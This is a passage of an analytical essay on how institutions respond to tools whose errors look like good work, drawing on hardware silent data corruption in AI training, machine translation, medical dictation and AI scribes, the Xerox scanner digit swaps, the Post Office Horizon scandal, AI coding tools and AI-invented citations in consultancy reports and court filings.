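Frequent failures also give engineers a reason to make recovery faster. While Google was training the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its hardware failed several times an hour. Each failure used to delay training by ten minutes or more while the system waited for replacement machines. Google changed the system to carry on with the remaining chips, which cut the delay to tens of seconds. This greatly reduced *r* in the cost model without making the hardware more reliable.

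Silent errors had been harder to deal with. In earlier runs, Google's engineers could need many hours to find the faulty machine, and then had to redo many training steps that might have been corrupted. They now immediately repeat any step with suspicious measurements and compare the results from each chip, which usually identifies a faulty one within minutes. They repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those repeats, or about 16 false alarms for every real one. That rate would exhaust hospital staff, but here a computer handles the alarms, and each false one only requires repeating a step.

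A silent error can be more expensive to trace when it is rare. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated what ByteDance would spend on finding a faulty chip by repeating the calculation until the error recurred.

| How often the error appears | Cost of diagnosis, as a share of the computing for a full training run |
|---|---|
| Every time | 0.03% |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 time in 100 | 2.9% |
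| 1 time in 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 290% |

In the last row of the table, finding one faulty chip by this method would take almost three times as much computing as training the whole model. The rarest errors would also spoil at least ten checkpoints before anyone noticed, compared with at most one for errors that appear every time.

If repair includes finding the cause, a rarer error can cost more in total than a common one. The simple cost model leaves this out because it treats the cost of each repair as fixed, so halving the error rate always halves the total cost. Engineers at ByteDance usually suspected the software first because hardware faults are so rare, and they sometimes spent weeks looking for a bug that did not exist.

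### When nobody knows the detection rate

Many of these calculations need a value for *d*, which institutions rarely have because they can't count the errors they miss. Panko thinks this explains why people are so confident in their spreadsheets. They remember the errors they fixed, feel that they are good at finding them, and have no idea how many remain. Auditors who examined 85 spreadsheets in detail found errors in 94% of them.

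A more thorough check can show how much the usual one misses. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the chips that silently corrupted data. They learned this by rerunning the actual training work, since some chips that passed general tests, and so would have seemed safe, failed on particular data.

The other way to measure *d* is to plant errors and count how many of them people or programs catch. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did this with Orthrus, a program that uses spare processor cores to check the results of cloud applications. It caught 87% of the planted errors with one checking core, 91% with two and 96% with four, so the gain per added core shrank. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so these figures are only estimates of how many errors Orthrus would catch in ordinary use.

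### When errors cluster

The calculations also assume that errors are spread evenly through a tool's output. Ma and colleagues found otherwise when they trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption and compared each machine's results with those of a healthy one. On some machines, errors came in bursts separated by long periods with none. Error rates also varied widely between machines. In one part of the training calculation, the worst machine got almost 3% of values wrong, while several made no errors.

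A clean record is less informative when errors cluster. Suppose all 40 of the polished tool's errors fall in one batch of 100 documents, perhaps because those cases involved an unusual kind of pension. If the office takes its 50 trial documents from the other 900, it will find no errors and learn nothing about the bad batch.

But clustering can also make the archive easier to recheck. Once someone catches an error in the bad batch, the office can find all 40 errors by checking those 100 documents, which takes 300 units instead of the 3,000 needed to check everything. An invented reference is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the same bibliography first.

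A good record can also go out of date. In the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter of the faults were found before the chips went into use, and 40% appeared after about a year. Google traced one set of errors to a software update that was itself correct but made servers rely more on rarely used instructions, which some of their cores carried out wrongly. A language model's record may go out of date in the same way when its developer updates the model or its users give it a new kind of work.

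Errors also vary in how much harm they do, so a single *L* can only be an average. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped individual bits while training a small language model on a processor that kept its numbers in groups of 32 bits. Errors in 22 of the 32 positions made no measurable difference to the model's performance, errors in four made it worse, and errors in the other six turned the model's results into "not a number", a code for invalid arithmetic.

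The most destructive errors were therefore also the easiest to notice. Errors in the four middle positions seem more worrying, because training continued and produced a worse model. The experiment shows which errors matter but not how often they happen, because the researchers injected errors far more often than they occur in practice.

Average cost is a good enough guide for an institution that can absorb its worst error, but a poor one if a single error could ruin it. An institution at that risk may sensibly spend more than the model's recommended amount to avoid missing any errors.

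### Blame and cost

People don't assign blame in proportion to cost, and the person who chooses a tool may care more about blame. Suppose a missed error really costs the pensions office 5 units. The polished tool is then the better choice, because it costs 152 units per 1,000 documents and the visible tool costs 216. But the official who signs the documents expects a scandal if anyone finds a polished error, and so treats each missed error as if it cost 50 units. By that count, the visible tool costs 396 units and the polished one 1,412, so the official rejects the tool that would have saved the office money.

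The opposite can happen when missed errors rarely come to light. Suppose each one costs a pensioner 100 units, but only one in twenty is traced back to the office, which must then repay the full amount. The office expects to pay 5 units per missed error, so counting only its own costs, the polished tool is again cheaper, at 152 units against 216. The office would then choose the tool whose missed errors cost pensioners seven times as much in total, and most of the pensioners affected would never find out.

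## Which error-prone technologies have institutions accepted, and which have they resisted?

Real institutions have faced choices like the pensions office's over translation programs, medical note-taking, office scanners, accounting software and AI coding tools. We can compare these tools by how often they erred, who could see the errors, the consequences of a missed error and how the institution responded. If the visibility of errors determined which tools institutions accepted, they would have been comfortable with crude machine translations and wary of tidy accounts produced by software.

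### Rough translations for the gist

The European Commission began using Systran, a rule-based translation program, in 1976. Its raw output often had odd word order and words that made no sense in context. Officials could still use it to learn roughly what a document in an unfamiliar language was about, then order a human translation if the document mattered. The Commission moved to a statistical system in 2013 and introduced neural translation in 2017. Its websites warn that machine translation gives only a basic idea of the content and that accuracy varies.

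Any reader of early machine translations could see that they were unreliable, though no single error rate covers fifty years of different programs and languages. A missed error usually did little harm, because officials did not treat the rough version as final. But if the program mistranslated the one sentence that made a document important, an official might put the document aside and never order the final translation that would have revealed the mistake.

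In 1966 the American government's advisory committee on language processing, ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Government funding for machine translation research then fell sharply. People who wanted finished translations had to pay someone to repair every visible error. The US Air Force, whose analysts mainly wanted to know what Soviet scientists were writing about, kept using machine translation.

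The Commission has also kept its translation service now that neural systems make errors that are harder to see. These newer systems are more accurate as well as more fluent, which is reason enough to keep using them, so we can't attribute the service's survival to visible errors alone.

### Dictation software and AI scribes

Medical dictation software turns a doctor's spoken words into text. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou et al., 2018) examined 217 notes from two American health organisations at each stage of review. The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. That rate fell to 0.4 after professional transcriptionists edited the notes, and to 0.3 after the doctors reviewed and signed them.

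Together, the transcriptionists and doctors removed about 96% of the errors, which is close to the detection rate assumed for the visible tool in the pensions office. But 42% of the signed notes still contained at least one error. Some dictation errors also read well. If the software drops the word "no" from "no chest pain", the note is grammatical but means the opposite of what the doctor said.

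These organisations accepted the software along with a routine for correcting its output. A hospital that buys the same software but leaves the checking to busy doctors is really making a different choice, because it may catch a much smaller share of the errors.

AI scribes record a consultation and use a language model to write a finished note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

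The notes also left out 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.5%), and the clinicians classed 286 of these omissions as major. The researchers were testing versions of their system that varied widely in performance, so these are not the error rates of scribes on sale today. We also can't compare them directly with the dictation figures, which count errors per word. But omissions seem to be a bigger problem than inventions, with more than three major omissions for each major invention. The AI drafts in the Yale study also left things out, which is hard for a reader to notice.

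Even transcription software can now make errors that read fluently. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. The Associated Press reported that year that Nabla, whose medical scribe used Whisper, deleted the original recordings to protect patients' data. Doctors who doubted a sentence could therefore check it only against their memory.

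Hospitals have adopted AI scribes anyway. Doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California used them in about 2.5 million consultations in a little over a year. The group estimated that the scribes had saved more than 15,000 hours of paperwork, or about 20 seconds per consultation. If doctors spent an extra half-minute per consultation looking for omissions, they would lose that saving. Doctors also reported that the scribes let them pay more attention to their patients.

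Hospitals have accepted both a tool that makes obvious errors and one, the AI scribe, whose errors read fluently. A doctor who uses a scribe can check the note against their memory of the consultation, but the next doctor to read it was not there.

### Scanners that changed the numbers

Some Xerox machines altered numbers in the documents they scanned, although photocopiers are supposed to be too simple to write anything false. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes how he and others scanned a construction plan in July 2013 and found that the copy gave the wrong floor area for several rooms. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13.

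The cause was the way the machines compressed images. The software cut each page into small patches, many containing a single character, and grouped the patches that looked alike. It then stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If the software mistook a small 6 for an 8, the copy showed a sharp 8 taken from elsewhere on the page.

A safer version of this method also stores the differences between each original patch and its replacement, so the computer can restore the page exactly. Xerox's software seems to have left out that step. More familiar kinds of compression tend to blur small print, which shows readers where to be careful. In the Xerox copies, the false digits were as clear as the true ones and in the same typeface, so readers had no such warning.

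People found the first errors because the numbers conflicted with something else on the page. On a floor plan, a room labelled 14 square metres was plainly larger than its neighbour, labelled 22. In a table of costs, a 65 had turned into an 85 and broken the ascending order. A wrong invoice number or medicine dose might not have conflicted with anything else on the page.

Kriesel gives no overall error rate, and there probably isn't a meaningful one, since the errors depended on the machine, the settings and the size of the print. One model made the same mistakes each time it scanned the plan, while another made different mistakes on each run. Comparing two scans of the same page could therefore have revealed the second machine's errors but not the first's.

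The fault had existed for eight years in hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox's support staff were amazed when Kriesel showed it to them. A vice-president then told him that the company knew characters could change in the "normal" compression mode, and that the 300-page manual mentioned it. Most people who used the copies would never have read that warning, and anyone who did couldn't have learned from it which digit to check.

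Xerox first said customers would be safe with the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the problem at those settings, and on 12 August the company confirmed a software bug that could affect all three compression modes. Ten days later it began releasing patches that removed the pattern matching.

Organisations could reasonably trust the patched machines again, because the patch had removed the cause of the errors. But an office that had shredded its paper originals could not recheck its old scans. Kriesel, who calls his legal analysis amateurish, argues that scans made with this kind of compression have no value as evidence even if they are correct, since nobody can prove what was on the paper.

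In March 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2, the image format these scans used, from archives. The ban went further than the fault required, since JBIG2 can also store pages without loss, and Kriesel blames Xerox's software, not the format. But archives could easily use other formats, and a mistake could have been permanent.

Among the five cases, this is the clearest example of an institution rejecting a technology because its errors looked like good work. The example is narrow, because archives kept accepting scans in other formats.

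The public record probably leaves out many other reactions. Companies that contacted Kriesel about their scans wanted to avoid publicity, and some did not want their employees to know. Xerox sold through many dealers and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines received the patch.

### The Post Office's accounts

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed managers who generally had to make up any missing money themselves. Faults in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing when it was not. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, demanded repayment and prosecuted managers for theft, fraud or false accounting.

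The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence that was false because of faults in Horizon. Other sub-postmasters lost their savings or businesses without going to court.

The people harmed by Horizon's errors noticed them straight away. A manager who had counted the cash carefully could see that the total on the screen was wrong, but not why. The errors were still polished, in the sense that a false shortfall looked the same as one caused by theft or a typing mistake. Head office saw an ordinary set of accounts with money missing.

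The managers' complaints should have led the Post Office to discover the computer system's faults. When many honest people report the same unexplained losses after a new system arrives, the system is an obvious possible cause. The Post Office instead treated the system's accounts as evidence against the managers who complained about them. Each conviction could then make the accounts look more reliable, because a court had apparently confirmed that money was really missing.

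Trusting Horizon also cost the Post Office little in the short term, because the managers bore the cost of its errors. Some paid the Post Office to cover losses that had never happened. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. By then, the Post Office had been defending the system for most of two decades, and the eventual damage to public trust was enormous.

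The Horizon case is strong evidence that an institution can trust a polished record far too much, but it does little to show that discovering polished errors destroys an institution's trust in its tools. The Post Office continued to trust Horizon even as managers kept reporting errors. When the public turned against the Post Office, people were angry about the prosecutions and denials at least as much as about the software.

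### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the managers' position worse. A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly and that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse had made the document inaccurate. The Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If someone does, the party relying on the document has to prove that the computer was working correctly.

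The Law Commission relied partly on the legal scholar Colin Tapper, who had argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from someone entering the wrong data. The law thus assumed that computer faults are visible, in which case the presumption would do little harm because a defendant could point to the error. It does much more harm when a fault shows up only as a plausible number.

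Defendants can challenge the presumption in theory, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that they are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the computer system. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled that access, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself.

From January to April 2025, the government consulted on changing the presumption. The main reason for caution, given in its consultation document, is that many prosecutions now involve computer evidence, including high-volume ones such as driving offences, and requiring proof in every case could overwhelm the courts. The government proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or an AI system's output, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

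Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records one of them asking in February 2026 what had come of the consultation and calling the presumption "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof". An amendment that peers debated in March would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have had to satisfy themselves that it was reliable.

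This would have avoided much of the burden of the 1984 rule, since a driver who accepted a speed camera's reading would not have triggered an inquiry into the camera. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, also cited a letter from the minister on how other countries handle such evidence. He noted that criminal courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany, which expects systems to pass formal tests, and in India, which has a strict legal procedure for authenticating digital evidence.

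After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot believed that she wanted to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a new law. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, which left the presumption in place. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, with rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for using it. Stricter compliance might help some defendants, but it is a smaller change than making the prosecution show that its software works.

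More than six years after the High Court's judgment, the legal system still trusts computer systems by default, much as the Post Office trusted Horizon. Practical difficulties explain some of the delay, but it also shows that institutions don't automatically check similar tools after discovering that a polished one has failed disastrously.

### Code that is almost right

Programmers know much more about their tools' errors than the Post Office's prosecutors seem to have known about Horizon's. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025.

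Stack Overflow (2025) found that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. Only 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint, from 66%, was solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that debugging AI-written code took more time.

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes the problem as output that looks plausible and compiles (the computer accepts it as a valid program) but still wastes time. Such code is a polished failure on first reading, but a programmer may soon expose the fault by running and testing it. A crash during testing makes the error obvious, while an error that passes every test and appears months later is more like one of Xerox's false digits.

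The decline in trust is harder to measure than the rise in use. The share of students with moderate or high trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, but the 2025 survey also added a neutral answer, which drew some respondents away from the other options.

The question changed again in 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) gave 14,304 respondents a choice between these descriptions of their trust in AI output:

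| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because someone who trusts AI only after checking its work might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 but counts as trusting it in 2026. We can't tell from these answers whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same.

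Favourable views recovered slightly, to 62%, so the picture of programmers steadily losing faith in the tools while using them more fits 2025 better than 2026. Use has remained high, at 83% of respondents, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). That figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones because the survey's question about use changed, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. Respondents also choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site or mailing list.

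The first row of the table is the most informative. Nearly half of the respondents say their trust depends on whether they can easily check the output, and only about one in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions. Their use of AI fits this pattern. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in familiar areas, where they know what a correct answer looks like. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on, where a missed error can do much more harm.

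In a 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company had strict rules against using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Those rules may have had more to do with security than with accuracy, since 81% of respondents worried about the security and privacy of their data. Even so, the share of respondents using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

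Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells programming knowledge to AI companies as a way to make their models more trustworthy. But that interest is unlikely to explain why respondents use AI for familiar code and keep it away from live systems.

### How far the cases support the hypothesis

| Tool | How often it erred | Who could see the errors | What a missed error could cost | What institutions did |
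|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | Often, especially at first | Most readers at first, fewer now | A wrong idea of a document | Used it for the gist |
| Medical dictation | 7.4 errors per 100 words before review | Usually doctors and transcriptionists | A false detail in a patient's record | Used it and paid for review |
| AI scribes | 1.5% of sentences unsupported in one set of tests | Mainly people who attended the consultation | A false or missing detail in a patient's record | Adopted them widely |
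| Xerox scanners | Unknown | Anyone who compared the copy with the original | A wrong price, measurement or dose | Trusted them for eight years, then repaired them |
| Horizon | Unknown | Branch managers, but not the cause | Debt, ruin or prison | Defended it and prosecuted its users |
| AI coding tools | Often enough for 66% of programmers to complain of near misses | Programmers who test the code or know the area | Anything from a wasted hour to a failed system | Used them daily, mostly for familiar code |

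No institution in these cases kept a tool with frequent visible errors while dropping a comparable one with rarer, polished errors. Hospitals had the most direct choice between the two kinds of tool, and they adopted both. These cases therefore offer little support for the strong version of the hypothesis. Xerox lost some trust and regained it with a patch, and the Post Office kept using Horizon through years of complaints.

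The evidence supports the prediction about the period before discovery much more strongly. Organisations filed altered scans for eight years without knowing it, and the Post Office relied on false accounts in court.

Even this support needs some caution, because the five cases are not a random sample. Xerox and Horizon are famous because someone eventually exposed their errors. The list can't include polished tools whose errors nobody has found, or tools that never made serious errors. Offices must also have soon abandoned many programs with obvious faults, and nobody writes histories of those. The sample therefore probably makes visible errors look more tolerable than they are.

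The cases also differ in ways other than polish that could explain the outcomes. The Commission could not realistically pay people to translate every document an official might want to glance at, so the alternative to a bad translation was no translation. A doctor without a scribe has to type the notes, often after hours. The stakes ranged from a misunderstood memo to a prison sentence.

The contrast between Xerox and Horizon is perhaps the most useful, since both produced wrong numbers that looked right and both companies at first denied the extent of the problem. Kriesel published his findings on 1 August 2013. By the next day, people around the world were telling him they had reproduced the fault, and Xerox confirmed it within two weeks. Anyone with an affected machine could print a page of numbers, scan it and compare the two. The sub-postmasters had no such test, because although they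 could count their cash, the records that might have explained why it differed from Horizon's figures belonged to the organisations accusing them or defending the software.

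## What happens when polished AI errors are found in official documents?

An invented reference is easier to expose than one of Horizon's false shortfalls, because anyone can search for the source it names. It's often harder to show that an AI invented it. Careless authors garbled references and dishonest ones made them up long before chatbots existed, so a false citation doesn't prove that anyone used AI. An admission is much better evidence, but institutions don't always make one.

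### Two consultancy reports

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book attributed to one of his colleagues. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted journalists. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

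In October, the government published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors, though that is the obvious explanation. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the repayment as A$97,587.11 on a A$440,000 contract, or about 22%. Anthropic's model Claude wrote that essay, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

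The consultancy KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents in October 2025. The report had been online for about eight months when GPTZero, a firm that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked its references and told the Financial Times that it contained AI fabrications. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the newspaper that the report had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

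According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian article about GPTZero's analysis, only five of the report's 45 references pointed to genuine sources as written. Another 28 named real organisations or articles but changed the titles and added invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify. The report also credited the airline Emirates with a chatbot that could change bookings by itself. The real product, a mobile assistant from 2023, could not do this.

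The organisations' denials are good evidence that the claims were false, but they don't show what produced the claims. Constantin treats KPMG's use of AI as settled, while The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) says only that the firm "apparently" used it. GPTZero benefits commercially from cases like this one, and KPMG was still investigating when both articles appeared. AI use is therefore likely, but less certain than in Deloitte's case.

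### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that it had come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

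This is the clearest admission in any of the cases because it connects a specific tool to a specific error. An individual also lost more here than in any other case, but we can't attribute that to the invented match alone. Police inspectors found other faults in the force's evidence, including exaggerated claims about violence at a match in Amsterdam. Guildford's first explanation to Parliament also turned out to be untrue, which gave people a reason to doubt his word as well as his force's research.

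### Footnotes for a health policy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 it issued new funding notices that required every programme to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties, a sex education group and a branch of Planned Parenthood sued.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes what one of their lawyers found when she checked the notices' seven references for body literacy. Two of the articles appeared to be entirely made up. Three had real authors who had published articles with similar titles in other journals, but those articles didn't support the department's claims. HHS had cited one of them on how teenagers make decisions, though it was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Nobody challenged the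 other two references.

On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that references like these were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was inferring from the pattern of errors and did not find that the department had used AI, although some headlines about the case say so.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) partly granted the plaintiffs' request while the case continues. Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* that the ruling halted rules that cut tens of millions of dollars from local grants. The department might well have lost even with accurate footnotes. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to programmes that rigorous studies have shown to work, and the department admitted in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy.

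Crosscheck points out that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. The KPMG report may have gone wrong in a similar way. According to InternetUA's account of GPTZero's analysis, a search tool followed its instructions too literally and began "finding" AI agents where none existed. If this is typical, invented sources will tend to support the weakest claims in a document, so they will do more harm than errors scattered at random. The pattern also suggests that an overseer with little time should check the weakest claims first.

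Both documents also contained many errors in which a real author or organisation appeared with the wrong details. These may be harder to catch than complete inventions. A search for *Schoolyard Games* finds no film, but someone who searches for one of the three misplaced articles finds a similar title by the right author and may stop checking.

### The courts' record

Courts have produced by far the longest list of polished AI errors found in official documents, but lawyers don't necessarily make more of these errors than consultants do. Court filings get scrutiny that a consultancy's internal memos don't. Each side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check the other's references, court decisions are on record, and judges often publish what went wrong.

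Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a public database of these decisions in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. He also includes some in which people alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call.

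Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States.

| American cases in the database, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' cases from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 so far | 4, 14, 207 and 361 |
| Lawyers' cases with the AI tool "implied" or "unidentified" | 466 |
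| Lawyers' cases with a professional sanction | 116 |

The database doesn't name the tool in about four-fifths of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT is the most common tool it does name, but it also lists products sold specifically to lawyers, so a firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal research software would still miss some of these errors.

Lists like this can also include people who say they never used AI. Newsroom America describes a Nebraska case, *State v. Smith*, that appears in a different database of AI failures. The lawyer denied using AI for the passage in question, and the court did not establish that AI was responsible. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list now has 100 entries. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) warns that some are only suspected or disputed, and that inclusion doesn't show that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

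None of these counts is an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 42,000. But many of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and in many others nobody checked the references. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has some interest in a reassuring figure. Charlotin, who has less reason to play the problem down, also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

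### Are the errors becoming rarer or harder to see?

Charlotin's figures for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it then listed only 117 for the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising for a while.

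The errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that wrote in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. These can be harder to catch than the errors in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, the legal writer Bryan Garner calls *Mata* the easy case, because a complete fabrication is much easier to catch. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the lawyer's argument.

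A falling count could therefore mean fewer errors, a lower detection rate *d*, or both. Better models would probably cause both, by inventing fewer cases and making subtler mistakes. The database doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes only the errors that people caught.

### Corrections that kept the errors

Once someone has pointed out a false citation, correcting the document ought to be simple. Several lawyers have failed to do it.

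NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal over a mortgage in New York. The borrower's lawyer cited six cases that did not exist. When the other side noticed, the borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. In a reply brief, the lawyer then admitted "a serious error" but again cited more fictitious cases. The papers for the appeal contained 23 fake citations in all.

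In Nevada, lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, sued several brothels with the help of a local lawyer who used AI. When an opponent pointed out false citations in one of their motions, they dismissed the complaints as quibbling. They then filed an amended motion that was supposed to fix the errors, but Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, says in his headline that it contained more fake cases. The court order he quotes describes two serious errors that remained: a case that did not exist and a real one that did not address the point.

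Both citations supported the motion's central claim that a contract signed under threat is automatically void in Nevada. A new local lawyer eventually told the judge that he could find no Nevada law supporting this claim. An honest correction would have meant abandoning the argument, which helps explain why the errors went uncorrected.

Other lawyers removed the false sources but kept the claims those sources were supposed to prove. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted the quotation marks around invented passages and left the false legal claims in place. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court called a similar correction a cover-up. Such edits make the document more misleading because readers no longer have a quotation to look up.

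As in the earlier calculation, each polished error that people catch suggests that others have got through. The sensible response to a single invented case is therefore to check every reference and every claim that depends on one. A lawyer who replaces only the references an opponent has listed, as if correcting typing errors, may leave other invented ones in place.

### Bans, rules and penalties

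Very few American courts have responded by banning AI. A tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists six court orders that prohibit its use, 224 that require lawyers to disclose it or verify its output, and 522 that only advise caution. Some of the strictest bans are in education. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) mentions that Berkeley's law school now bars AI from most coursework.

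Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use helps a judge see which filings may need a closer look, but it doesn't make anyone look, and a dishonest lawyer can say nothing. A rule that requires checking applies whatever tool the lawyer used. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one state's new requirement that filings include verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The requirement for accurate citation matters more as the errors become subtler. Vaquill notes, however, that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI and decided against it.

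Courts have relied heavily on penalizing the lawyers responsible, and several have said that what a lawyer did once the error was found affected the outcome. The examples in this table come from Vaquill and from Charlotin's database.

| Case | What the lawyers did about the errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Defended the invented cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had made up | $5,000 |
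| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Noticed the problem before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims | $110,204, the highest figure for an American lawyer's case in the database |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Did not fully accept responsibility | $2,500 |
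| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

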